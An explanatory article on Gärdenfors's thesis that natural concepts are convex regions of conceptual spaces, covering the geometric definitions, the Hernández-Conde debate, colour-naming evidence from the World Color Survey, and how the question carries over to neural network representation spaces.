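# Are natural concepts convex regions in the representation spaces of neural networks?

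## Concepts as regions of a similarity space

A conceptual space is a geometric model of how people compare things. Each object is a point, and the distance between two points represents how dissimilar the two objects seem. A concept is a region of the space, so "red" is the set of all points that count as red. Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, has developed the theory since the late 1980s, most fully in the books *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) and *The Geometry of Meaning* (2014). Its best-known thesis is that natural concepts, meaning those that people readily learn, name and generalize from, are convex regions. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. If two shades count as red, every shade between them should also count as red.

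Gärdenfors made this claim about human minds. Artificial neural networks also represent their inputs as points in a space, often with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers have begun to look for convex concepts there too.

### Quality dimensions and domains

The axes of a conceptual space are quality dimensions, which are the respects in which things can be alike or different. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) gives temperature, weight, brightness, pitch and the three dimensions of ordinary space as introductory examples. Gärdenfors means "dimension" literally, since each one has a geometric structure. Weight is a half-line that starts at zero. Hue forms a circle, because going from red through yellow, green, blue and violet leads back to red. Some dimensions have no more structure than a family tree. Biological species, for example,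 are separate classes, but the distance between two species can be measured by counting the steps along the branches that connect them. By this measure, whales are closer to rats than to fish.

These are dimensions of experience, which can differ from those of physics. For example, hues form a circle, although wavelengths of light do not. Researchers therefore have to find the structure of a dimension by psychological measurement. A standard technique is multidimensional scaling, which Gärdenfors and Williams describe in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*. Experimenters ask people how similar pairs of stimuli are, and an algorithm then searches for a low-dimensional arrangement of points whose distances match the answers. People can also learn new dimensions. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and they learn to separate the two only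 at about the age of five. Newton made a comparable distinction in physics when he separated mass from weight.

Psychologists call dimensions integral if people can't perceive one without the others. Nobody can see the hue of a shade without also seeing its lightness and saturation, or hear the pitch of a tone without its loudness. Dimensions that people can judge separately, such as size and brightness, are called separable. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions. For example, hue, saturation and lightness make up the colour domain.

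The distinction has consequences for distance. Suppose that two objects differ by 3 units on one dimension and by 4 on another. Under the Euclidean metric the distance between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5, the length of a straight line. Under the city-block metric, also known as the Manhattan metric, it is 3 + 4 = 7, the length of a walk along a street grid. Psychological experiments going back to 1950 suggest that the Euclidean metric fits people's judgments better within a domain and the city-block metric better across domains. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, combine the two. They compute a Euclidean distance inside each domain and add up the results:

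d(x, y) = Σ (over domains) w_domain · √( Σ (over dimensions in the domain) w_dim · |x_dim − y_dim|² )

The weights w represent how much each domain and dimension matters, and they change with the context. Similarity falls as the distance d grows. Gärdenfors models it as e^(−c·d), where c is a positive constant. With c = 1, two objects have a similarity of 0.37 if they are one unit apart and 0.14 if they are two units apart.

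Gärdenfors (2019), in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, points out that psychologists use the better fit of the Euclidean metric as one of their tests for whether dimensions are integral. The match between integral dimensions and the Euclidean metric is therefore part of the definition, so it cannot be evidence that the metric is right.

A property such as red, round or sweet occupies a region of a single domain, while an object concept such as apple or dog extends over several. Gärdenfors represents an object concept as a set of regions, one in each relevant domain, together with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the regions are correlated. The concept of an apple would combine regions of colour, shape and taste with the information that colour changes with ripeness. The prototype of such a concept, its most typical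 instance, can leave many properties unspecified. The prototypical bird has a certain shape but presumably no particular colour or age.

Gärdenfors claims that apple shapes form a convex region of the shape domain, so any shape that lies between the shapes of two apples should be an apple shape too. A critic had offered the apple as a counterexample, because the dent at its stem makes it non-convex as a physical body. Gärdenfors answers that the shape of one apple is a single point in the domain, and that his claim concerns the whole class of apple shapes.

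### The convexity criterion

Gärdenfors proposed the criterion in *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and AI* (1990), where he wrote that a property is "natural only if the region is convex". Täljedal's *Conceptual Space and Projectibility* quotes the passage at length to criticise it. Natural properties, in Gärdenfors's paper, are those that people may use in inductive inference, as when they have seen many green emeralds and expect the next one to be green. He wanted to exclude the contrived predicates that the philosopher Nelson Goodman had used to show that logic alone cannot pick out these properties.

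The 2000 book has a firmer wording: "A natural property is a convex region of a domain in a conceptual space." What had been a necessary condition now reads like a definition, and it applies only to single domains. For object concepts, the book has a second criterion, the list of regions, weights and correlations described above. The original text of this criterion does not require the regions to be convex. Bechberger and Kühnberger add the word "convex" when they restate it, and Gärdenfors's own 2014 book includes it too. In 2004, Gärdenfors put the thesis in its most general form, the convexity criterion: a natural concept is a convex region of a conceptual space. The differences between these versions matter because evidence that colour words are convex within the colour domain directly supports the claim about properties, but is only weak evidence about object concepts such as "dog".

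The term "natural" covers artifacts as well as things found in nature, so car is a natural concept just as rabbit is. It excludes arbitrary groupings, such as animals that resemble flies from a distance, a category in an encyclopedia invented by Jorge Luis Borges. Gärdenfors conjectures that most concepts with a simple word in some natural language are convex regions. In 2004 he called convexity a necessary but perhaps not sufficient condition for naturalness. The shades between two neighbouring turquoise samples on a paint chart also form a convex region, but people don't need a word for it.

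In his 2019 reply, Gärdenfors also describes the convexity criterion as a testable prediction that could turn out to be false, and as the source of most of the theory's empirical content. If the definition of a concept guaranteed convexity, there would be nothing to test. The same concern applies to neural networks, where part of the convexity that researchers measure could be a by-product of how engineers build the networks.

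### Betweenness and the shape of a region

Convexity rests on the notion of "between", and distance supplies one. A point b lies between a and c if

d(a, b) + d(b, c) = d(a, c),

that is, if a detour through b adds nothing to the journey. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the points that satisfy this are exactly those on the straight line from a to c. A full metric is not strictly necessary. Gärdenfors and Williams note that one can also start from betweenness itself and lay down axioms for it, which makes the idea usable for dimensions that have an order but no measurable distances.

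A region might instead satisfy a condition weaker than convexity. Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, orders connectedness, star-shapedness and convexity from weakest to strongest. The last row of the table adds the counterpart of convexity for concepts with degrees of membership.

| Condition | Requirement | Example in the plane | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
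| Connected | A continuous path inside the region joins any two of its points | A ring | Two separate discs |
| Star-shaped | There is a central point such that everything between it and any other point of the region is inside | An L-shape | A ring |
| Convex | Everything between any two points of the region is inside | A filled disc | An L-shape |
| Quasi-concave | For every threshold, the points with at least that degree of membership form a convex set | A single round hill | Two separate hills |

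An L-shaped region can be star-shaped without being convex. One example combines a flat rectangle, with x from 0 to 2 and y from 0 to 1, and an upright one, with x from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 2. The region is star-shaped because straight lines from (0.5, 0.5), the middle of the square where the rectangles overlap, reach every other point without leaving the region. But it contains (2, 1) and (1, 2) and not the point halfway between them, (1.5, 1.5), so it is not convex. Critics of the convexity criterion often propose replacing it with star-shapedness because a star-shaped region still has a centre that can serve as a prototype.

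Every convex region is star-shaped, and every star-shaped region is connected. In a one-dimensional domain such as weight, the three conditions are equivalent, because any connected part of a line is convex. There the convexity criterion rules out only concepts with gaps, such as "very light or very heavy". It becomes a strong claim in two or more dimensions.

Many concepts have no sharp edge. Some shades are clearly red, others only more or less so. A function C can represent this by giving each point a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Such a function is quasi-concave if the membership of any point between two others is at least the lower of their two memberships. For example, C(x, y) = e^(−(x² + y²)/2), a round hill with its peak at the origin, is quasi-concave. The points with a membership of at least 0.5 form a disc with a radius of about 1.18. Every other threshold above 0 also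 gives a disc, except 1, which gives a single point. If membership is instead the higher of two such hills with peaks at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), it is 1 at both peaks but about 0.01 halfway between them, so this function is not quasi-concave.

Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, require the logarithm of C to be concave. This condition is slightly stronger than quasi-concavity and also keeps graded concepts well behaved when one combines them. Gaussian membership functions satisfy it, as does an ordinary convex region if its points have membership 1 and all others have membership 0.

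### The metric decides what lies between

Since betweenness comes from distance, changing the metric changes which regions are convex. Under the city-block metric, the points (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 7 units apart. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the first and 4 from the second. These distances add up to 7, so (3, 0) lies between the two points, as does every other point of the rectangle they span. A convex region must therefore contain the whole rectangle spanned by any two of its points. As Bechberger and Kühnberger observe, the only convex regions under this metric are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A disc of radius 1 around the origin is not convex, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (1, 1), which lies between them.

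Bechberger and Kühnberger regard the convexity criterion as a problem for object concepts, whose domains Gärdenfors combines with the city-block metric. Their example is the concept "child" in the domains of age and height. Children grow, so its region should be a slanted ellipse in which low age goes with low height. The ellipse is convex under the Euclidean metric, but under the city-block metric a convex region has to be a box with sides parallel to the axes, and a box that covers the ellipse also includes a two-year-old who is 1.60 metres tall. They prefer to require only that concepts be star-shaped. They propose this for artificial systems that need to represent correlations geometrically, and do not claim that human concepts are star-shaped.

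In a curved space, betweenness can be defined by geodesics instead of straight lines. The straight line from Lund to Sydney, for example, passes through the Earth, so the relevant route is the geodesic, the shortest path that stays on the surface. A set is geodesically convex if it contains the shortest paths between its points.

A set of hues can be convex along the hue circle without being convex in the plane. Suppose the fully saturated hues lie on a circle of radius 1, with red, yellow, green and blue at the four quarters and grey at the centre. The arc from red to yellow is convex along the circle because the shorter path between any two of its hues stays within the arc. It is not convex in the plane because the straight line from red at (1, 0) to yellow at (0, 1) leaves the circle. The midpoint of that line, (0.5, 0.5), is only 0.71 from the centre. It represents a duller orange, which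 is in the full colour domain but not on the circle of saturated hues.

Along the color circle, arcs shorter than half the circle are convex, and longer ones are not, except for the full circle. The arc from red through yellow and green to blue covers three quarters of the circle. It is connected but not convex, because the shortest route from blue back to red goes through the purples, which are outside the arc. An arc of exactly half the circle also fails if it includes both endpoints, because the two routes between them are equally short and one leaves the arc.

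The same choice of path arises in neural networks. The points that a network produces for real photographs or sentences may lie on a curved surface within a much larger space, so a straight line between two of them may pass through parts of the space that no real input maps to. Researchers have therefore used two convexity scores, one measured along straight lines and the other along shortest paths through the data.

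### Combining regions

When two convex regions overlap, their overlap is also convex. Suppose a and c are both in regions A and B. Everything between a and c is in A, because A is convex, and in B for the same reason, so it is in the overlap. This argument works for any metric, provided it is the same for both regions. For example, if "warm colour" and "pale colour" are convex, so is "warm and pale colour".

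The union of convex regions, which corresponds to "or", need not be convex. The union of the blue shades and the yellow shades leaves out colours that lie between the two, which fits the intuition that "blue or yellow" is not a natural concept. Some unions are convex, as when two rectangles stand side by side and form a larger one. Bechberger and Kühnberger show that if several convex regions all share at least one point, their union is star-shaped, with the shared points as its centre. The L-shape above is the simplest case, and they build their own representation of concepts from overlapping boxes in the same way. Negation does not preserve convexity either, since the region outside a disc surrounds a hole.

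### From conceptual spaces to neural networks

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable parameters, organised in layers. The first layer turns the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a list of numbers using weighted sums and a simple nonlinear step. The next layer does the same with that list, and so on up to the output. Training gradually adjusts the parameters until the outputs on many examples are what the developers want. The list of numbers at a given layer is called an activation vector. If it has 768 entries, it is a point in a 768-dimensional space, the representation space of that layer. Each photograph has one such point at each layer, as does each word or word fragment in a language model.

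A network's representation space resembles a conceptual space in that objects are points and, in many trained networks, similar objects are close together. Gärdenfors placed conceptual spaces between symbolic models of thought and neural networks, which in his view lacked a higher-level theory of representation. But the resemblance is incomplete. The axes of a representation space have no predefined meanings such as hue or weight, nothing ensures that its distances match human judgments of similarity, and each layer has its own space. Anyone who asks whether a network's concept of a dog is convex therefore has to specify the layer and the metric.

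Researchers must also specify which set of points they mean. A decision region is the set of all points in a representation space that the network assigns to one class when its remaining layers process each point as if it came from a real input. Researchers can test any point in the space to see whether it belongs to the region. The activation vectors of a thousand photographs of dogs, by contrast, are isolated points with gaps between them, so researchers need a rule for when the space between them counts as part of the concept of a dog.

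Linear probes and fine-tuning are also common in this research. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activation vectors of one layer while keeping the network frozen. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class and picks the class with the highest result. If the probe can tell dogs from cats, information about the difference is present at that layer in an accessible form, whether or not the network uses it. A probe has its own decision regions, which may differ from the network's. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a narrower task. For example, a network that has learned general features from millions of unlabelled images may be trained further to name animal species. This changes its weights and can move or reshape the regions in its representation spaces.

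In these terms, Gärdenfors's thesis raises two questions about neural networks. The first, which researchers can examine directly, is whether trained networks represent concepts as convex regions. The second is whether convexity would help a goal that refers to a concept carry over to situations that training didn't cover. This matters in practice because developers use examples to train models to pursue goals, and a model may learn a goal that agrees with the intended one on those examples but differs from it in new situations, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. A convex concept would at least include every case that lies between its known instances.

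## The arguments that natural concepts are convex

Gärdenfors gives four main reasons for expecting natural concepts to be convex. People organise concepts around prototypes, convex concepts are easy to learn and remember, the perceptual concepts that researchers have measured tend to be convex, and convex concepts help people understand each other. Hernández-Conde objected to all four in the journal *Synthese* in 2017, arguing that none of them requires concepts to be convex. Gärdenfors replied in 2019.

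### Prototypes

People find some members of a category more typical than others. Robins, for instance, seem better examples of birds than eagles do, and eagles better than chickens. Gärdenfors argues that convexity would explain these differences, because some members of a convex region are closer to its centre than others. He also derives convexity from prototypes. If people store a prototype for each concept and assign every new object to the concept with the nearest prototype, they divide the space into a Voronoi tessellation with one cell for each prototype, and under Euclidean distance every cell is convex.

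To prove this, take two prototypes p and q. A point x is at least as close to p as to q if |x − p|² ≤ |x − q|². After multiplying out, |x|² cancels and leaves

2x · (q − p) ≤ |q|² − |p|²,

where the dot stands for the sum of the products of the coordinates. This inequality is linear in x, so the points that satisfy it are those on one side of a flat boundary. With p = (0, 0) and q = (3, 0), the boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, at 1.5. The points on one side of a flat boundary form a convex set, because if two points satisfy a linear inequality, every point on the line between them does too. If there are more prototypes, the cell of p is the overlap of several such half-spaces, one for each rival, and an overlap of convex sets is convex. Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009), in *Voronoi Languages*, use the same half-space argument.

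Hernández-Conde accepts the geometry. His objection is that a prototype theorist has no reason to expect more than star-shaped regions. Suppose that an object o is closer to its prototype p than to any rival q, and that a lies on the line from o to p. Then

d(a, q) ≥ d(o, q) − d(o, a) > d(o, p) − d(o, a) = d(a, p).

In words, moving from o to a brings the object closer to p by the full length of the step and closer to q by at most that length, so a belongs to the same concept as o. This holds for the Euclidean metric, the city-block metric and the metrics between them, but only for lines that end at the prototype. Two outlying members can still have a non-member between them. For example, take prototypes at (0, 0) and (5, 3) under the city-block metric. The point (3, 0) is 3 from the first prototype and 5 from the second, and (0, 6) is 6 from the first and 8 from the second, so both belong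 to the first concept. The point halfway between them, (1.5, 3), belongs to the second concept because it is 4.5 from the first prototype and 3.5 from the second.

Star-shaped regions explain typicality as well as convex ones do, since their members also lie at different distances from the prototype. Gärdenfors concedes that prototype theory by itself supports only star-shapedness. He presents convexity as a stronger hypothesis that leads to richer predictions.

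The convexity proof also depends on the Euclidean metric. Hernández-Conde cites a 1972 experiment in which Handel and Imai fitted a family of metrics to people's classifications. The metrics differ in an exponent, which is 1 for the city-block metric and 2 for the Euclidean one. The best fit for integral dimensions was 1.7, and at that value nearest-prototype cells are not exactly convex. Gärdenfors answers that only experiments can show whether people's concepts in such spaces are non-convex too.

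Even a Euclidean space is no guarantee if some concepts attract objects more strongly than others. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs and hardly any foxes may be quicker to call an ambiguous animal a dog. Hernández-Conde suggests modelling this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by a weight such as 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples the person has seen. The weight is 2 after a single fox and close to 1 after very many dogs. Only the ratio matters, so one can equally well divide the distance to the fox prototype by 1 and the distance to the dog prototype by 2. With the fox at (0, 0) and the dog at (3, 0), an animal at (x, y) counts as a fox if

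√(x² + y²) ≤ ½ √((x − 3)² + y²).

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives (x + 1)² + y² ≤ 4. The fox cell is therefore a disc of radius 2 around (−1, 0), and the dog cell is everything outside it. The dog cell is not convex, because it contains (−4, 0) and (3, 0) but not (−0.5, 0), which lies between them.

The region outside the disc isn't star-shaped either, since the disc blocks the straight line from any point in the region to some other point in it. Unequal weights thus undermine star-shapedness as well as convexity. Hernández-Conde notes that weighted cells can have holes or consist of separate pieces, and he does not propose star-shapedness as a new requirement. How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the weights. After five foxes instead of one, the weight is 1.2, and the fox cell is a disc with a radius of about 8.2, whose edge is almost straight near the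 two prototypes. Gärdenfors accepts that weights can produce non-convex regions but knows of no psychological data that support this way of categorizing.

Hernández-Conde also takes concepts in Gärdenfors's theory to be the cells of a Voronoi tessellation, but Gärdenfors denies that all concepts arise in this way. He says that "long" and "heavy" have no prototype, yet cover convex parts of their dimensions. Some convex divisions of a space also can't come from prototypes. Suppose a scale has a wide category, from 1 to 11, between two narrow ones, from 0 to 1 and from 11 to 12. Each boundary would have to be halfway between the prototypes on either side of it, so the wide category's prototype would have to lie within one unit of both 1 and 11, which is impossible.

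The best example of a category also isn't always at its centre. Van Rooij and Brochhagen review evidence that people sometimes judge members by their closeness to an ideal. For example, the best food to eat on a diet has no calories. The convexity proof still holds, because it allows a prototype to be anywhere in its cell, but the evidence weakens the inference from typicality to a region with a privileged centre.

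### Economy of learning and memory

*Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds* (Warglien and Gärdenfors, 2011) says the main argument for convexity in the 2000 book was that it makes concepts easier to learn. The premises are that people have limited memory and must learn most concepts from a few examples, and that regions with regular shapes are easier to remember and learn than oddly shaped ones. Evolution should therefore have favoured minds with regular concepts, as the psychologist Roger Shepard had proposed in 1987.

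Gärdenfors uses the Voronoi tessellation to show how convexity could make concepts easier to remember, apply and learn. Someone who knows twelve colour words would have to remember only twelve prototypes, each a point in a three-dimensional space, instead of a label for every shade. That is 36 numbers. They could classify a new shade by comparing it with the twelve prototypes, and a few examples of each colour would be enough to estimate its prototype.

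Hernández-Conde agrees that this is efficient, but he attributes the efficiency to the prototypes. In the example of the fox and the dog, one has to store only two points and two weights, even though the dog region has a hole in it. The economy argument would need a further reason why convex regions are more efficient than non-convex ones that are equally easy to describe. Gärdenfors doesn't separately answer this objection in his reply.

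Natural concepts may be convex because convexity lets learners fill in the gaps between examples. If a learner knows that a concept is convex, three examples in a plane are enough to infer that every point in the triangle between them belongs to it. If the concept is merely star-shaped, the learner can infer this only for points on the lines from each example to the centre, and only if they know where the centre is. The advantage exists only where concepts are in fact convex, since a learner who fills in the gaps of an L-shaped concept will make mistakes. The argument is more persuasive for words than for categories fixed by nature, because learners who fill in gaps will over time change what a word means.

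### Perception

The third argument is inductive. Psychologists have measured the spaces in which people compare colours, vowels and tastes, and Gärdenfors cites evidence that many familiar categories in these spaces are convex. If other natural concepts have the same kind of geometry as these perceptual ones, they should be convex too.

Hernández-Conde questions the second premise because all of this evidence comes from the senses, and nothing guarantees that more abstract domains have the same structure. He has a similar doubt about the experiments on distance. They covered few domains and relied on conscious judgments, so their results may reflect how people carried out the task. He also points out that Gärdenfors acknowledged in his 2014 book that evidence about colour does not automatically extend to other domains. Gärdenfors agrees that there is no guarantee and describes the extension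 as a hypothesis to be tested in each domain.

If abstract domains regularly get their geometry from perceptual ones through metaphor, their concepts might be convex too, but the mappings that Warglien and Gärdenfors describe for metaphor don't guarantee this. They analyse "the peak of a career" as a transfer of geometric structure from physical space to a space of time and social status. The mappings only keep nearby points near each other, so they can bend straight lines, as when a square is deformed into a disc, and turn a convex region into a non-convex one. The perceptual argument remains an extrapolation from a few well-studied domains, and its strength depends on how varied those domains are.

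### Communication

Warglien and Gärdenfors argue that convexity also helps people agree on what they mean. They represent two speakers' possible states of mind as spaces C₁ and C₂, so the pair's joint state is a point x = (x₁, x₂) in C₁ × C₂. Each exchange of words changes both speakers' states of mind, and a function f maps the pair's current point to the next. A "meeting of minds" is a fixed point of f, a state in which f(x) = x and further talk changes nothing. In their simplest example, which involves no words, a child points at something, and the adult's gaze moves until both are looking at the same thing and each can see that the other is.

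By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has at least one fixed point. Here, compact means that the space is bounded and includes its boundary, and continuity means that similar thoughts lead to similar reactions. In one dimension, if a continuous function f takes the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, then f(x) − x is at least 0 at the left end and at most 0 at the right end, so it equals 0 somewhere in the interval. A set with a hole can lack this property. For example, a quarter turn leaves the centre of a full disc in place, but a ring doesn't include its centre, so the same turn moves every point of the ring.

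A language has finitely many words, so f can't be exactly continuous if people communicate only in words. Warglien and Gärdenfors answer that prototypes can serve as the corners of a network of triangles, and that a function defined on those corners can approximate a continuous one if the triangles are small enough.

This argument gives little support to the convexity of individual concepts, because the theorem applies to the whole space C₁ × C₂ and not to the regions within it. Two people could divide a convex colour space into very irregular categories, and a continuous f would still have a fixed point. The whole space doesn't need to be convex either. An L-shaped space can be continuously deformed into a disc, so a continuous f from that space to itself also has a fixed point. Warglien and Gärdenfors say that convexity is not necessary, and they offer the argument as an inference to the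 best explanation. They also acknowledge that people at a fixed point may still misunderstand each other, as in a 1960 American court case in which two companies had signed a contract for chicken and then could not agree on what "chicken" meant.

A result from game theory bears more directly on individual concepts. Jäger and van Rooij, in *Language Structure*, describe a game in which a sender sees a randomly chosen colour and utters one of a fixed number of words. A receiver who hears only the word guesses the colour. Both players receive a payoff equal to the similarity between the colour and the guess, whichever word is used. If the receiver has one guess for each word, the sender does best to choose the word whose guess is nearest to the colour, which divides the space into Voronoi cells. The receiver does best to guess the point with the highest average similarity to the colours in the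 cell. In a Nash equilibrium, where each strategy is a best reply to the other, all the words have convex meanings if distance is Euclidean.

Jäger and van Rooij suggest that speakers drift towards such a vocabulary without anyone designing it. Speakers hear their own words, and a habit grows stronger when what they understand is close to what they meant. In *The evolution of convex categories* (2007), Jäger concludes that linguists need not treat convexity as a basic fact about meaning, because it results from the evolution of communication under very general assumptions.

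Jäger and colleagues prove a precise version. They assume that the things to communicate fill a compact convex part of a Euclidean space, that any of them can occur, and that the players' loss is a convex function of the distance between the thing and the guess. The best possible vocabularies then use all the available words and divide the space into Voronoi cells. For example, suppose a point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the loss is the squared distance, and two words meet at a boundary K. The best guesses are the midpoints K/2 and (1 + K)/2, and the boundary must be halfway between them, so K = ½. The average loss is then 1/48, compared with 1/12 for one word. In a square, two words can divide the space into two rectangles or, with a higher average loss, two triangles. Both divisions are equilibria with convex words, so players can have convex words even when their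 vocabulary is not the best possible.

Hernández-Conde considers it circular to cite this research in favour of convexity, because Jäger assumes the Euclidean metric and so could not have obtained any other result. Gärdenfors replies that the accusation presupposes that he takes all concepts to be Voronoi cells. That reply does not address the dependence on the metric. Still, "circular" is too strong, because players could divide a Euclidean space into irregular regions if they did not share an interest in small errors.

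The result depends on both assumptions, and the assumption about payoffs is as questionable as the one about the metric. Suppose that a kind of mushroom is poisonous when small or large but safe when medium-sized. Two foragers with only two words would do best to use one word for both small and large mushrooms, and that category is not convex on the scale of size. Gärdenfors could reply that the foragers need another dimension, toxicity, on which the poisonous mushrooms would be close together.

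### Disputed cases

Hernández-Conde also gives examples of concepts that seem to violate the criterion. He observes that swans are white or black, and that any path through the colour space from white to black passes through colours that swans do not have. The colours of swans would form a disconnected region, which therefore cannot be convex. Similarly, he argues that apples can be red or green but not the orange in between.

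Gärdenfors replies that colour does not determine whether something is a swan. The concept excludes no colour, so its region in the colour domain is the whole domain, which is convex. People would call a yellow bird a swan if it were like a swan in every other respect, just as European explorers did when they saw black swans in Australia. This is a good answer because it distinguishes the swans that exist from those the concept would admit. Young swans are also often grey. However, the reply would become an excuse if theorists could drop a domain from a concept whenever the known examples left a gap there. They need independent evidence of whether a domain matters, for instance from asking people to classify pictures of swans in unfamiliar colours.

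The dent in an apple is irrelevant, because the whole outline is one point in the shape domain. But Gärdenfors also claims that the class of apple outlines is trivially convex. Hernández-Conde had modelled them as epicycloids, the curves that a point on a circle traces as the circle rolls around another circle. The only variable is the rolling circle's radius, r, and any value of r between those of two apples gives another apple outline. This argument proves very little, because r multiplies every term in the curve's equations, so changing it changes only the outline's size. Real apples also differ in how flat, lopsided or deeply dented they are. Gärdenfors admits that nobody can test his prediction about shapes directly until someone specifies the structure of the shape domain. The apple therefore neither refutes nor confirms his prediction.

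The concept of a mountain would be easier to test. Gärdenfors describes it as roughly a triangle in a space of width and height, because a very high formation is a mountain whatever its width, while a low and very wide one may not be. Hernández-Conde notes that the sloping side of the triangle could just as well curve inwards, which would make the region non-convex. He has no evidence that it does, but researchers could find out by asking people to label landforms of different heights and widths.

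A last objection concerns verbs, which Gärdenfors represents as changes from one state to another. Hernández-Conde argues that if states are regions, a verb must stand for all the changes from any point in one region to any point in another, and that it is unclear whether these changes form a convex set. They do in the simplest case, where each change is a pair of points, one from each region, because the set of all such pairs is convex if both regions are convex.

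### Convexity as a prediction

Gärdenfors's general reply is that Hernández-Conde mistakes a testable prediction for a requirement. Most of the objections show only that convexity could fail, which Gärdenfors welcomes. *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces* (Gärdenfors, 2019), the published version of the reply, calls the criterion "an empirically testable law for concepts".

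He is right that a possible counterexample is not an actual one. But the reply does not repair the four arguments, which were meant to make convexity plausible before anyone tested it. The reply also conflicts with the 2000 book, which words the claim like a definition, so that a non-convex property would not count as natural.

To test the criterion, researchers therefore have to identify natural concepts by some other sign, such as having a simple word that children learn early. They also have to fix the space in advance, including its domains and metric, using similarity judgments that do not rely on the category names. They have to define "between" in advance too. In an article on word classes, Gärdenfors holds that colour words and prepositions require polar convexity, which defines betweenness by angle and distance from a centre. The arc of hues from red to yellow, for example, is convex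 under this definition but not under the one that uses straight lines. Researchers who chose between the two definitions after seeing the data could count many concepts as convex that would otherwise be counterexamples.

With these choices fixed, a counterexample would be a natural concept for which people accept two items but reject a third that lies between them. The rejection would have to recur across people and occasions, because similarity judgments are noisy and most concepts have vague edges. One well-established counterexample would refute the claim that all natural concepts are convex. If the claim is only that natural concepts tend to be convex, one counterexample would not settle it, and researchers would have to compare natural concepts with arbitrary groupings of similar size in the same space.

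## Tests on colour words and other human categories

Colour is the easiest domain in which to test the convexity criterion, because researchers have both a measured similarity space and records of colour words from many languages. In *Natural color categories are convex sets*, Jäger (2009) used both to check whether colour words have convex meanings, as his earlier work on communication games had predicted for words in general.

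### The World Color Survey

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay published a comparison of colour words in 20 languages, based on speakers who lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. Critics objected to their methods, and in 1976 Kay and colleagues began a larger study, the World Color Survey. Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey* reports that it covers 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers each. Interviewers showed every speaker 330 coloured chips, one at a time and in random order, and asked which basic colour term of the language applied. Of these, 320 combine 40 hues with 8 levels of lightness, and the other ten run from black through grey to white.

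Jäger (2010), in *The semantics of color terms*, describes the method in detail. He located the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space whose axes run from black to white, red to green, and blue to yellow. Distances in CIELAB approximate how different two colours look, so it can serve as a conceptual space.

Individual speakers' answers are very noisy, so Jäger first cleaned them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. He represented each colour term as a point with 330 coordinates, one for each chip, giving how many of the term's users applied it to that chip. The first 15 directions accounted for 91.6% of the variation, and Jäger treated the rest as noise. He replaced each speaker's categories with their nearest approximation in those 15 dimensions, then assigned every chip to the term that fitted it best. If nearly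 everyone in the survey gives two chips the same name and one speaker does not, this procedure tends to erase the difference.

To test for convexity, Jäger trained a linear classifier for each pair of a speaker's categories. Each classifier is a plane through CIELAB that separates the chips of the two categories with as few errors as possible. A speaker with six colour terms needs 15 planes. The region of each term is the overlap of five half-spaces, one for each of the other terms, so it is convex by construction. On average, 93.7% of the chips, or about 309 of 330, were in the region of their own term.

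In his 2009 paper, Jäger concludes that the data support Gärdenfors's hypothesis for "all languages of the world". He is more cautious in *Colors, features and power laws*, where he says that colour terms form convex regions "with a good approximation". The cautious wording fits the data better, since about 21 chips per speaker are on the wrong side of some boundary.

The dimension reduction probably raises the figure, because it removes departures from the survey's common patterns, and some of these departures will make a speaker's category non-convex. But it can't produce convexity by itself, because it uses only the names that speakers gave, not the chips' positions in CIELAB. It can therefore group neighbouring chips only if speakers tend to do so. Jäger also reports that the result depends little on how many components he keeps.

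*Convexity is a Fundamental Feature of Efficient Semantic Compression in Probability Spaces* (Skinner, 2025) later reported high convexity in the same survey without this step. Skinner used plain naming frequencies and calculated an average of 0.93 for the 110 languages, on a different scale that runs from 0 to 1. However, Skinner pooled all speakers of a language, which also hides individual quirks. The evidence for convexity is therefore better for the vocabulary a community shares than for the categories of a single speaker.

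### Colours that the survey left out

Jraissati and Douven (2018), in *Delving Deeper Into Color Space*, point out that each of the 320 chromatic chips had the highest saturation available for its hue and lightness. These chips therefore cover the surface of the space of possible colours, and only the greys lie in its interior. A straight line between two points on the surface usually runs through the interior, so the survey has no data on most of the colours between two chips.

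This makes some tests of convexity too easy to pass. Suppose researchers test only four colours, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) on a circle, and people use one word for the first and third and another for the second and fourth. None of the tested colours lies between two others, so the data contain no direct violation of convexity. Yet the two categories can't both be convex, because the lines connecting their members cross at the centre, which would have to belong to both. Jäger's test would detect this, since no straight line separates the two pairs. His result shows that names on the surface are largely compatible with convex categories throughout the colour space, although it doesn't show how people name the colours inside.

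Kay and three colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that it was an open question whether a word for unsaturated colours names an unbroken volume of colour space. Jraissati and Douven review partial evidence. In a Swedish study, the words for brown, beige, pink and olive green applied only to colours of middle to low saturation. In another study, the seven participants struggled to name one region inside the space, and used words such as "peach" and "tan" there.

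Jraissati and Douven asked English speakers online to name colours at all levels of saturation, and analysed answers from 1,177 people to 1,332 colours. These data could extend Jäger's test to the interior of colour space, at least for English. Researchers would first have to decide how to treat compound answers, which made up a third of the responses, because counting "light blue" as a separate category may change the shape of the "blue" region.

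### Convex vocabularies and ease of learning

If colour words are close to convex, it may be because convex words are easier to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2020) tested this in *Ease of learning explains semantic universals*, using artificial colour vocabularies that varied in how convex they were. They trained small neural networks to name colours with each vocabulary and measured the networks' accuracy.

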